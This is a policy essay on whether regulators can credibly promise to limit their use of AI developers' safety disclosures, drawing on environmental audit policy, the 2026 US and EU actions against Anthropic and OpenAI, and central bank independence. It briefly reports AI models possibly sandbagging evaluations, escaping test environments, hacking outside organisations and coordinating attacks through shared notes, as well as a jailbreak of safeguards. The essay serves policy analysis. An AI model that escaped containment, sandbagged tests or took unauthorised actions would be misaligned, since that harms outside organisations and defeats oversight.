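Suppose an authority catches one polluter in ten and fines it $1 million. A company that dumps chemicals can expect to pay $100,000 on average. The authority now offers a fine of just under $100,000 to any polluter that reports itself. Dumping costs almost the same as before, so the offer hardly affects whether a company dumps, but a company that has dumped now prefers to report it. Kaplow and Shavell identify two benefits. The authority saves the cost of detecting polluters who come forward, and those polluters face a certain fine instead of the risk of a larger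 one.

How large the discount must be depends on how likely the authority is to catch those who stay silent. If the full fine is $1 million and the authority would discover only one hidden test result in a hundred, the fine for those who report has to be below $10,000. Even a fine of zero might not be enough to persuade an AI developer to report, because the regulator could still delay its launch.

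The example also assumes that the polluter knows what it has done. A company that is unsure whether its pipes leak must first decide whether to inspect them. If they do leak, it expects to lose $100,000 by never inspecting (a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine) and about the same by inspecting and reporting the leak. It would therefore pay for the inspection and gain nothing, apart from any benefit of repairing the leak. An inspection also leaves records that a prosecutor could use.

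In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) distinguish the problem of getting companies to test for violations from that of getting them to correct what they find. They find the conventional remedies inadequate and propose tying fines to how hard the company investigated. A company that searched thoroughly and found a leak would pay less than one that had not searched. To apply this to AI, a regulator would have to measure how hard a developer had tried to find a model's dangerous abilities.

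### The evidence from environmental audits

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried a version of the discount. Under its Audit Policy, adopted in 1995, it lowers punitive fines for companies that find their own violations and promptly disclose and correct them. The policy addresses the fear that whatever a company discovers about itself will be used against it, a fear that AI developers may share.

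The EPA cited the policy's record as proof of success. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) tested that claim by comparing the violations companies disclosed with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor. An earlier version of the study (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) reports that disclosures were more likely to concern faulty reporting than emissions.

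We would see this pattern if companies disclosed small faults and kept quiet about large ones, or avoided looking where they might find large ones. But there are other explanations. Inspectors presumably concentrate on serious violations, so their cases would look worse even if companies hid nothing. Paperwork errors are also easy to find and to correct as quickly as the policy requires.

*Corporate self policing and the environment* compared all 551 companies that disclosed at least one violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had not used the policy but had been caught breaking an environmental law in the same period. Large companies were more likely to disclose, and again the disclosures mostly concerned reporting rather than emissions or permits. The study found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure.

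Short and Toffel (2008) reached a different conclusion about inspections. They found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and also if the law gave them immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. The findings on inspections may differ partly because every company in the comparison group of the 551-company study had already been caught. Those companies had probably faced more inspection than most, which would make any effect of inspections harder to see.

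The finding on immunity is the most relevant to limited-use promises because it links disclosure to a legal limit on one use of the information. It suggests that companies respond to such limits, at least when inspectors might find the violation anyway. AI developers face much less risk that inspectors will find violations they don't disclose.

In 2011, the same two researchers found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators shifted inspections away from them. This is evidence against the idea that companies disclosed under the policy only for show. It is weaker evidence that disclosing caused the improvement, since companies that already intended to improve may have been the most willing to come forward.

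### What is known about AI developers

For AI, the best evidence concerns how little developers show outside evaluators. In April 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that its preliminary tests of OpenAI's o3 model were "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning that they could have missed the model deliberately performing badly. METR also had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. Uuk (2026) quotes this report in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, submitted to the European Commission on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

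Uuk also cites a January 2026 study by Charnock and colleagues, which found that developers typically let outside evaluators send a model questions and read its answers but not examine its internal workings. According to Uuk, evaluators broadly agree that they need enough time with a model to evaluate it thoroughly, and current practice gives them less time than the most capable models require. Some of this evidence may already be dated, because Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in October and November 2026 to embed outside evaluators.

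These limits on access are well documented, but the reasons for them are not. A developer that distrusts regulators might keep outsiders away from its model's internals so that they find less. It might just as well be protecting trade secrets, guarding against theft of the model or trying to meet a launch date. Many of the evaluators are private groups that cannot fine or restrict developers, so fear of regulators is a less obvious explanation. But a private group's findings can still reach a government.

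The other likely responses to distrust are mostly conjecture. The simplest is to test less thoroughly. A developer can stop testing while the results still look reassuring and truthfully report that the model failed at a dangerous task. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, warn that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. The warning deserves some weight because several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind, but the paper gives no example of a developer doing this. They add that the duty could also discourage developers from rushing ahead at the expense of safety.

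A developer can also choose a test that reveals little. A pass/fail test, for example, doesn't show a regulator whether a model passed easily or barely. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, show that these simple tests are likely to dominate the market when sellers choose their own tests. They also find that raising the standard for a pass can improve outcomes.

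Developers can also limit the damage from a bad result by running their most demanding tests after launch. The result can then no longer delay the launch, though it can still lead to a recall or a fine. Developers might also avoid writing results down. An engineer who suspects that a safeguard is weak can mention it to a colleague and fix it without recording a finding that anyone would have to report. The experience of cyber insurers makes this plausible, but outsiders would rarely see it happen. Better evidence would have to come from developers' own records, such as the hours they spent on each test before and after a reporting duty took effect.

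Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures about Mythos and Astra suggest that developers look hard for alarming results and report them. But such results also show how capable a model is, which may appeal to customers and investors in a way that a failed safeguard does not. If distrust is reducing disclosure, the effect is therefore more likely to show up in tests of safeguards than in tests of what a model can do.

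### Compulsory reporting and the effort behind a test

A legal duty to report can replace trust mainly for results that already exist. Kolt and colleagues expect penalties for careless or deliberate misreporting to push developers to set up proper reporting procedures. Such penalties have much less effect on results developers have not yet produced.

Polinsky and Shavell accept that compulsory disclosure would be the better rule if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate. But regulators know too little for that, even with simple products. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and do not require tests of how long the brake cables last. A rule for AI could specify which dangers to test for, how much computing power to use and how many days to spend. A developer could comply using a team that lacked the skill,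 or the wish, to get the best performance from the model. The rule would also need constant revision, because a test that challenges one model may be trivial for the next.

Liability might give developers a reason to test that does not depend on disclosure rules. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, if firms must pay for all the harm their products cause, however careful they were, customers do not need to know the risk, and compulsory disclosure makes no difference. Firms then use what they learn from testing to set prices that reflect the risk. The model fits a severe AI accident poorly, because the harm could exceed what the company could pay and many of the victims would not be its customers.

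The regulator can also run its own tests. A draft EU regulation of March 2026 would let the Commission demand access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the systems it runs on, as well as every level of access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission could also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing. If the evaluators found a dangerous ability that the developer had reported as absent, that would be evidence that the developer's test was weak. Occasional unannounced checks would give the regulator a rough measure of the effort the developer puts into testing, which Pfaff and Sanchirico's proposal needs.

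The measure would be rough because a gap between the two results can have innocent causes, such as a testing technique invented after the developer ran its own evaluation. And if the regulator's evaluators are less skilled than the developer's, or have less time, they will miss the same dangers that a half-hearted test missed, and the two results will match. Uuk notes that the draft does not say how long an evaluation should last, and asks for longer evaluations of the riskiest models and for access to versions without safeguards.

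## What governments did with AI safety information in 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold back a third. In October the European Commission sent both companies formal questions about accidents they had disclosed. Developers can now consider these precedents when deciding what to tell a regulator.

There is no case on the public record of officials breaking a limited-use promise. To break one, officials would have to promise to restrict their use of information, receive it from a developer relying on that promise, and then use it in some other way.

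| Case | Had officials promised limited use? | Did the developer disclose the information? | Did officials exceed a promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls on two Anthropic models | No public promise; the president had told agencies to draft terms | Mostly no; Amazon's researchers found the flaw | No known promise to exceed |
| US request to limit the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | No public promise | Yes, before launch | No known promise to exceed |
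| EU inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic | None reported, apart from general confidentiality rules | Yes, in public and in documents for the AI Office | No; enforcing the AI Act is the Office's job |

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It is probably the closest the federal government has publicly come to promising AI developers that it will limit its use of what they disclose. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under section 3(b)(ii), a developer could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

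Under section 3(b)(ii) of the order, government access to AI models would be subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order does not specify the purposes for which officials may or may not use what they learn. In effect, it leaves the agencies to write the terms that would bind them, with a deadline of 1 August. The requirements apply only to access to models, so they might not cover a developer that briefs officials on its test results.

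The assurance about licensing, in section 3(c), covers only what is "in this section". It prevents officials from citing section 3 as their authority for a licensing scheme but does not stop them from relying on another law.

Section 5(a) keeps those other laws available by preserving every power agencies already have. The Commerce Department could still control exports, and prosecutors could still bring cases. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Hacking offences generally require intent, so a developer whose model escapes by accident is an unlikely target. But nothing in the order stops prosecutors from using what a developer disclosed under section 3, so section 5(a) works like an unconditional escape clause.

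Under section 5(c), the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer could not rely on it to sue an agency that ignored the use requirements. A signed agreement might give the developer separate rights, but no agreement under the framework is public.

Presidents put clauses like 5(a) and 5(c) in almost every executive order, so they are not a sign of bad faith. But they do make an executive order a poor commitment device, because the government can break a promise made in one without legal consequences. Developers could not rely on their existing arrangements with the Commerce Department's testing centre either. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) points out that the order gives the centre no role. Its undertakings would therefore not bind the agencies now in charge.

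### The export-control order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The government already knew a good deal about both. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK institute and private groups had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total over the preceding weeks. A source close to the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and met no objection.

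Accounts of 12 June differ. Anthropic's side says officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national-security threat without describing it. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix a flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

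At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required the company to get government approval before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including those it employed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. That law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used this power to control shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never this broadly. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI,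 thought the order stood on "very shaky legal ground", partly because Congress had not written these powers for models that people use over the internet.

If the department did have the power, the letter was compatible with the executive order signed ten days earlier, because section 3(c) restricts only section 3. Many people saw a reversal anyway. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) describes an administration doing what it had said it would not do. The gap between these two readings is a warning to developers that a reassurance can be legally accurate and still give them little protection.

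On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also agreed, among other things, to look proactively for security risks, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Reuters saw and the broadcaster DW described.

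### Where the information came from

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the order's origins. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 after its release found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order came after the government learned of the Amazon report.

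The immediate trigger for the order was something another company discovered in a product already on sale. A limited-use promise to Anthropic would not have helped, even if officials had kept it perfectly, because it would have covered only what Anthropic disclosed. No one has reported that the government's own pre-launch tests of Fable contributed to the order.

One disclosure by Anthropic may have contributed. In the weeks before the launch, the company gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that were to receive an earlier version of Mythos. The administration approved the list, and Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the additions damaged officials' trust in Anthropic and that the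 NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

If the list did contribute, Anthropic's disclosure helped bring about the restriction. But nobody has reported a promise about how officials would use the list, and Anthropic presumably shared it so that they could check who had access to the model.

Amazon also disclosed safety information without controlling how the government used it. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. It is unclear whether he expected the government to act against a single company, in which Amazon had invested at least $13 billion. Other companies that test models they buy or resell may now be more careful about what they tell officials, though those that compete with the developer may be more willing to share information.

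### Arguments for and against the order

The case for the order rests on the underlying model's abilities. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the same model with stronger safeguards, so a hole in those safeguards might have given attackers the full ability. Amazon and five other companies had found such a hole, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

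Officials could not establish in a day how far the problem went. Withdrawing a model is reversible, unlike a cyberattack on a bank. An official told Axios that the administration singled out Anthropic's models because no others reached the level Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a strongly critical paper from the Center for American Progress, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

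Critics reply that the flaw was minor. Anthropic found that much weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the Amazon report's one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the conclusion that the flaw was minor, and it was Anthropic that showed Moussouris the report. But Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

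The procedure drew as much criticism as the decision. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and it says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Some people suspected retaliation because Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon in court after refusing contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use of its models. Sacks denied any connection, according to Tom's Hardware. The government has not published its reasons, so outsiders cannot determine whether the decision was retaliatory.

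Current evidence suggests that the flaw did not justify a recall. But most of that evidence did not exist when officials had to decide, and the argument for caution was much stronger on 12 June than two weeks later. Anthropic's experience supports the idea that an alarming result makes officials want to use disclosed information more widely. Within about a day of hearing from Amazon, officials went from asking for a repair to using a power that nobody had applied to an AI model in this way before.

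### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's case is closer to what developers fear, because the company itself gave the government the information. Before launching its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, it briefed officials on its plans and on what the models could do. Officials then asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners, and it agreed, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The company had planned an open launch. It also reported that Sol, the strongest version, had not reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety framework.

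The request followed concerns at the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy. The administration was to approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. By 8 July it had cleared the models for a broad launch, so the restriction lasted about twelve days.

There is no sign that officials had promised not to use the briefing this way. Section 3(b)(iii) of the executive order provides for developers and officials to choose early users together, so OpenAI could have foreseen a staged launch. But the framework did not exist yet, and nobody had published rules on when the government might ask for a staged launch.

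It is hard to tell how voluntary OpenAI's agreement was. The Center for American Progress treats the controls on Anthropic, imposed two weeks earlier, as an implicit threat to every other developer. That is plausible, though OpenAI described its agreement as the best route to a wide release and said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. A twelve-day delay is much less damaging to a developer than a recall, so the two cases may have given developers more reason to brief officials before a launch, even though OpenAI's briefing led to a restriction.

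### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework should contain the use requirements mentioned in section 3(b)(ii), but the administration decided not to publish it.

Some of the framework's contents have come out through people who attended a briefing for companies on 4 August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national-security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said neither condition was clearly defined. Companies are to submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and officials from several parts of the administration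 will review them. The government will keep the models in high-security environments and log in detail who gains access.

Secure storage protects a model from theft, and access logs could help show which officials had handled it. Neither limits what reviewers may do with what they learn. The full document may contain such a limit, but sharing the review among several agencies would make it harder to enforce, because each agency has its own powers and its own reasons to act on a bad result.

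Even the companies that attended may not be able to check the terms. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that they were "essentially relying on memory". The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the document under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The records total 60 pages and include a seven-page framework dated 31 July. The office withheld the framework under exemptions including those for classified information and internal deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

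Secrecy weakens any promise the framework contains, though officials may have good reasons for it. Developers cannot cite the wording in public, and journalists and members of Congress cannot tell when an agency has broken the promise. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) found people in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer their models because they knew too little about the framework. This is some of the most direct evidence from 2026 that expectations affect disclosure, but it concerns companies that do not know the terms. Companies that know the terms and distrust them might behave differently.

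### The European inquiries

The European cases began with accidents during testing. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations.

At a security conference in August, OpenAI researchers traced the incident to early May, when AI agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where agents shared partly finished attacks and divided up the work, according to an account that Nolan summarises. Other developers can learn from this disclosure, but an investigator would also want to know why nobody stopped the agents in May.

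On 2 August the European AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave it documents voluntarily. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Constantin (2026) relays these findings in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. If they went out that widely, a company that had disclosed nothing may have received one too.

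Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* on 6 December that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, citing a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales for breaching the Act.

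None of these reports mentions a promise to use the companies' documents only for learning from the accidents, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules mainly restrict who may see such documents. Anyone who sends evidence to an enforcement body should expect it to consider enforcement, so the Commission has broken no known promise. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the AI Office could not yet enforce these rules, but it gained that power a few weeks later. The companies knew that date in advance, but a regulator may later gain other powers that developers cannot foresee, while still holding everything they have told it.

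It is also unclear whether the Act applies to these accidents. It exempts research, and lawyers argue that the exemption covers both accidents because they happened during tests. The counterargument is that the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the accidents could count as a failure to do so during internal research.

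The answer will affect what developers disclose and how they test. If the lawyers are right, OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered evidence about conduct that the Act did not regulate, and an investigation would lead other developers to disclose less about accidents in testing. If the Commission is right, a test that goes wrong can lead to a fine. Some of the most revealing tests, in which a model has real tools and few safeguards, are also among the most likely to go wrong. A developer could respond by containing its models better, as the Commission would want, or by running fewer of these tests, which the Commission would struggle to detect.

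A developer that lends a model to a government tester also risks publicity about accidents that the tester's own choices helped to cause. Nolan reports that the UK AI Security Institute disclosed 19 unauthorised actions that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took against real people and organisations during its tests in July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards.

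### What developers are likely to expect

Developers now have good reason to expect the US government to act quickly on an alarming result, and it may use powers unrelated to the scheme through which it received the information. It might restrict a release or approve customers one at a time without publishing its reasons. In the simple game set out earlier, a developer shares results only if it thinks the chance of wider use after a bad result is below 0.4. After June, a developer could reasonably put that chance above 0.4 for a model with exceptional hacking abilities.

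Yet the companies involved did not visibly become less willing to share information with the government. When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic offered officials earlier access to models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. OpenAI had briefed officials on GPT-5.6 while the controls on Anthropic were still in force. One person familiar with the Anthropic dispute told Axios that companies would now avoid antagonizing the White House.

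Fear can produce this kind of cooperation as easily as trust can. Staying silent protects a developer only if nobody else will find the problem and the government will leave an unexamined model alone. Amazon's discovery undermined the first assumption for models already on sale, and the export controls undermined the second. Such pressure can get a developer to attend meetings and hand over models but, like compulsory reporting, it does less to make the developer search hard for faults. If the events of 2026 reduced what regulators learn, they probably did so by lowering the quality of private testing.

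These cases cannot show whether a regulator would keep a clear limited-use promise, because no published promise of that kind covered them. They also involve only two developers, one of which was already in a bitter dispute with the administration. The companies' statements about their motives are weak evidence too, because they made them while negotiating with the same officials.

The public record probably also makes governments look less restrained than they are. Recalls make the news, but the public may never hear about an official who reads a worrying result, helps the developer fix the fault and does nothing more. Developers that have dealt with officials in private may know of such cases, so they might expect more restraint than the public record would justify.

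## Independence and the record of central banks

In June 2026 the White House and the Commerce Department, rather than the evaluators who had tested the models, decided to restrict what Anthropic and OpenAI could release. One possible remedy is to make the regulator independent, so that elected politicians cannot give it orders, dismiss its head or cut its budget. Many governments have done this with their central banks, largely because of time inconsistency. *The fallacies of central bank independence* (Forder, 2022) calls the change an "extraordinarily rapid global revolution" and says it effectively ended with the Bank of England Act of 1998.

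### The temptation to inflate

Employers and workers usually agree wages months ahead, and the figure depends on how much inflation they expect. If the central bank then lets prices rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people and unemployment falls for a while. Inflation that everyone expected has no such effect, because wages already allow for it. Kydland and Prescott used this example in 1977, and Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, developed it into the standard model. A simple version fits on one line:

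society's payoff = b × (π − πᵉ) − ½π²

Here π is inflation, in percentage points above society's preferred rate, πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they set wages, and b is the benefit of each point of surprise inflation.

By the time the bank acts, wages and πᵉ are fixed. A little more inflation then brings a benefit of b per point and does harm of π per point, so the bank raises inflation until π equals b. Suppose b is 4. If people had expected no excess inflation, four points of it would give society a payoff of 8 (16 − 8), so a bank that has promised zero is tempted to break its promise. But people can predict this and expect four points, so the inflation doesn't raise employment and society's payoff is −8. If the bank had been unable to inflate, the payoff would have been 0. Economists call these four excess points inflation bias.

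### Rogoff's banker and Walsh's contract

A law that fixed inflation (π) at zero would remove the bias but also stop the bank from helping in a recession. Suppose surprise inflation is worth more in bad years (b = 6) than in good ones (b = 2), both kinds of year are equally likely, and people set wages before they know which is coming. The bank should then respond to the kind of year it faces.

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, suggested appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In this example, a banker who gives inflation five times as much weight as society does will choose π = b/5. Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, instead proposed a contract that ties the banker's rewards to actual inflation. If the banker loses 4 for each point of inflation, the banker will choose π = b −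 4.

| Who sets inflation | Inflation in a bad year | Inflation in a good year | Society's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banker who shares society's values | 6 | 2 | −6 |
| A fixed rule of zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rogoff's banker | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A banker under Walsh's contract | 2 | −2 | 2 |

Rogoff's banker removes most of the bias but does too little in bad years. In Rogoff's model, this makes employment vary more than it should when the economy suffers large shocks, so the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. The best multiple in this example is five, and a banker who cared only about inflation would do no better than the fixed rule. Walsh's contract does better because the charge of 4 cancels the average temptation and leaves the banker free to respond differently in good and bad years.

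*Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* (Svensson, 1995) showed that a government can get the same result without changing anyone's pay if it gives the bank a target below the inflation rate the government wants. This holds at least when unemployment in one year does not carry over into the next. In the example, the target would be four points lower.

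Governments have rarely tried anything like Walsh's contract. Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, thought New Zealand's system came closest, though it was still largely untested. The government could dismiss the central bank's governor for missing an agreed inflation target. Inflation went slightly above the 2% ceiling in the mid-1990s, but the governor, Don Brash, kept his job.

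### What would make an official keep the promise

Both remedies apply to the game set out earlier, in which a regulator with a bad result gets 30 from keeping its promise and 40 from using the result more widely. An official chosen in Rogoff's way might care enough about future disclosures to value keeping the promise at 45. Under a contract like Walsh's, any official who broke the promise might lose 50, which would reduce the value of wider use to −10.

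A penalty of fixed size also lets the official respond to emergencies. If a result is so alarming that wider use is worth 400, the official will accept the penalty and use it, since the remaining 350 is still more than 30. If one bad result in ten is that grave, the developer puts the chance of a breach at 0.1 and still expects to gain 6 by sharing, so the penalty works much like an escape clause. An official who cared only about keeping promises would do nothing with such a result, like a central banker who ignores a recession.

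Finding the right official would be harder for an AI regulator than for a central bank. A central bank's job is to deliver the low inflation it promises, so a government that wants the promise kept can appoint someone zealous about the job. An AI regulator's job is to protect the public, and the more zealous an official is about that, the more tempted they will be to use a bad result in ways the regulator promised not to. Rogoff's remedy would therefore require someone unusually worried about what developers will stop disclosing next year, and a minister would struggle to defend that appointment after an accident.

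### Legal and actual independence

Neither remedy works if ministers can overrule the official. Once people have set their wages, the government wants the surprise inflation that it appointed a strict banker to refuse, so it may order the banker to allow it or look for someone more obliging. Legal independence is the protection that statute gives the bank against such interference. Actual independence is the freedom the bank has in practice, which also depends on custom, personalities and whether politicians obey the statute.

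*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) presents one of the best-known indices of central bank independence. It scores the central bank laws of 72 countries on 16 criteria, from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent). The criteria cover the governor's appointment and dismissal, control over policy, the bank's official objectives and the limits on its lending to the government. The limits on lending make up half the score in the weighted index.

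Researchers have measured central banks' actual independence by counting how often their governors changed. Argentina's governors lasted about a year on average, although their legal term was four years. Turnover is a crude measure, because a governor who always does what the finance minister wants may stay for decades and so be rated highly independent.

Indices of central bank independence measure how easily politicians can control an official body. Someone could score AI regulators in the same way, but a regulator with a perfect score might still use the results developers disclose however it liked.

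### The evidence on inflation

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988, scoring central bank independence from 1 to 4. Germany and Switzerland had the top score and averaged about 3% inflation a year. Spain and New Zealand had the lowest scores and averaged about 8%. Independence had no clear relation to growth or unemployment, so countries seemed to get lower inflation without hurting their economies.

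Cukierman and colleagues also found that inflation was lower in rich countries whose central banks had more legal independence, but they did not find this in developing countries. Inflation in developing countries was higher where central bank governors changed more often. A strong statute seems to achieve little where politicians can ignore it.

Even in rich countries, the link between central bank independence and low inflation may have another cause. Posen (1993), in *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation*, argued that the cause was the financial sector. Banks tend to oppose inflation, and where they have political influence they may secure both low inflation and an independent central bank. Once Posen accounted for the strength of this opposition, independence no longer helped to predict inflation. Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ Across Countries?*,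 examined 62 countries from 1973 to 1994 and found that openness to trade, political stability, public debt and earlier inflation helped explain the differences, while central bank independence explained very little.

Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, combined the results of 59 studies. They found publication bias, meaning that studies were more likely to appear in print if they showed an effect. After correcting for it, they still found that independence lowered inflation. But in a second paper that year, *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Revisited*, they used annual data for more than 100 countries and let the effect differ by country. The effect was statistically significant in only a minority of the countries.

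The more relevant question for a limited-use promise is whether independence makes people believe officials' promises. If it does, then when an independent central bank sets out to reduce inflation, people should quickly come to expect lower inflation, and fewer people should lose their jobs as it falls. Posen (1998), in *Central Bank Independence and Disinflationary Credibility*, looked for this pattern in 17 rich countries and did not find it.

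Investors reacted when the British government announced in May 1997 that the Bank of England would set interest rates itself. Spiegel (1998), in *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Expectations*, compared the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds and inferred that expected inflation fell by roughly half a percentage point. This was a single event, but because the announcement was a surprise, the fall is easier to attribute to independence than differences between countries are.

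Newer research examines political pressure directly rather than statutes. Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, used reports on 118 central banks from 2010 onwards and found that, on average, about a tenth of them were under pressure. Inflation was higher where there was pressure, and banks with strong legal protection also came under pressure.

Drechsel (2024), in *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, used archives to count meetings and calls between US presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six. Many such contacts are innocent, so Drechsel relied on one well-documented case, in which Nixon pressed the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, to loosen monetary policy before the 1972 election. Drechsel estimates that six months of pressure half as strong as Nixon's would eventually raise prices by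 about 7 or 8% without increasing output. Burns gave in to the pressure even though the law protected him from dismissal without cause.

Together, these studies suggest that actual independence lowers inflation, at least in rich countries. The evidence that a statute alone can do so is much weaker.

### Whoever grants independence can withdraw it

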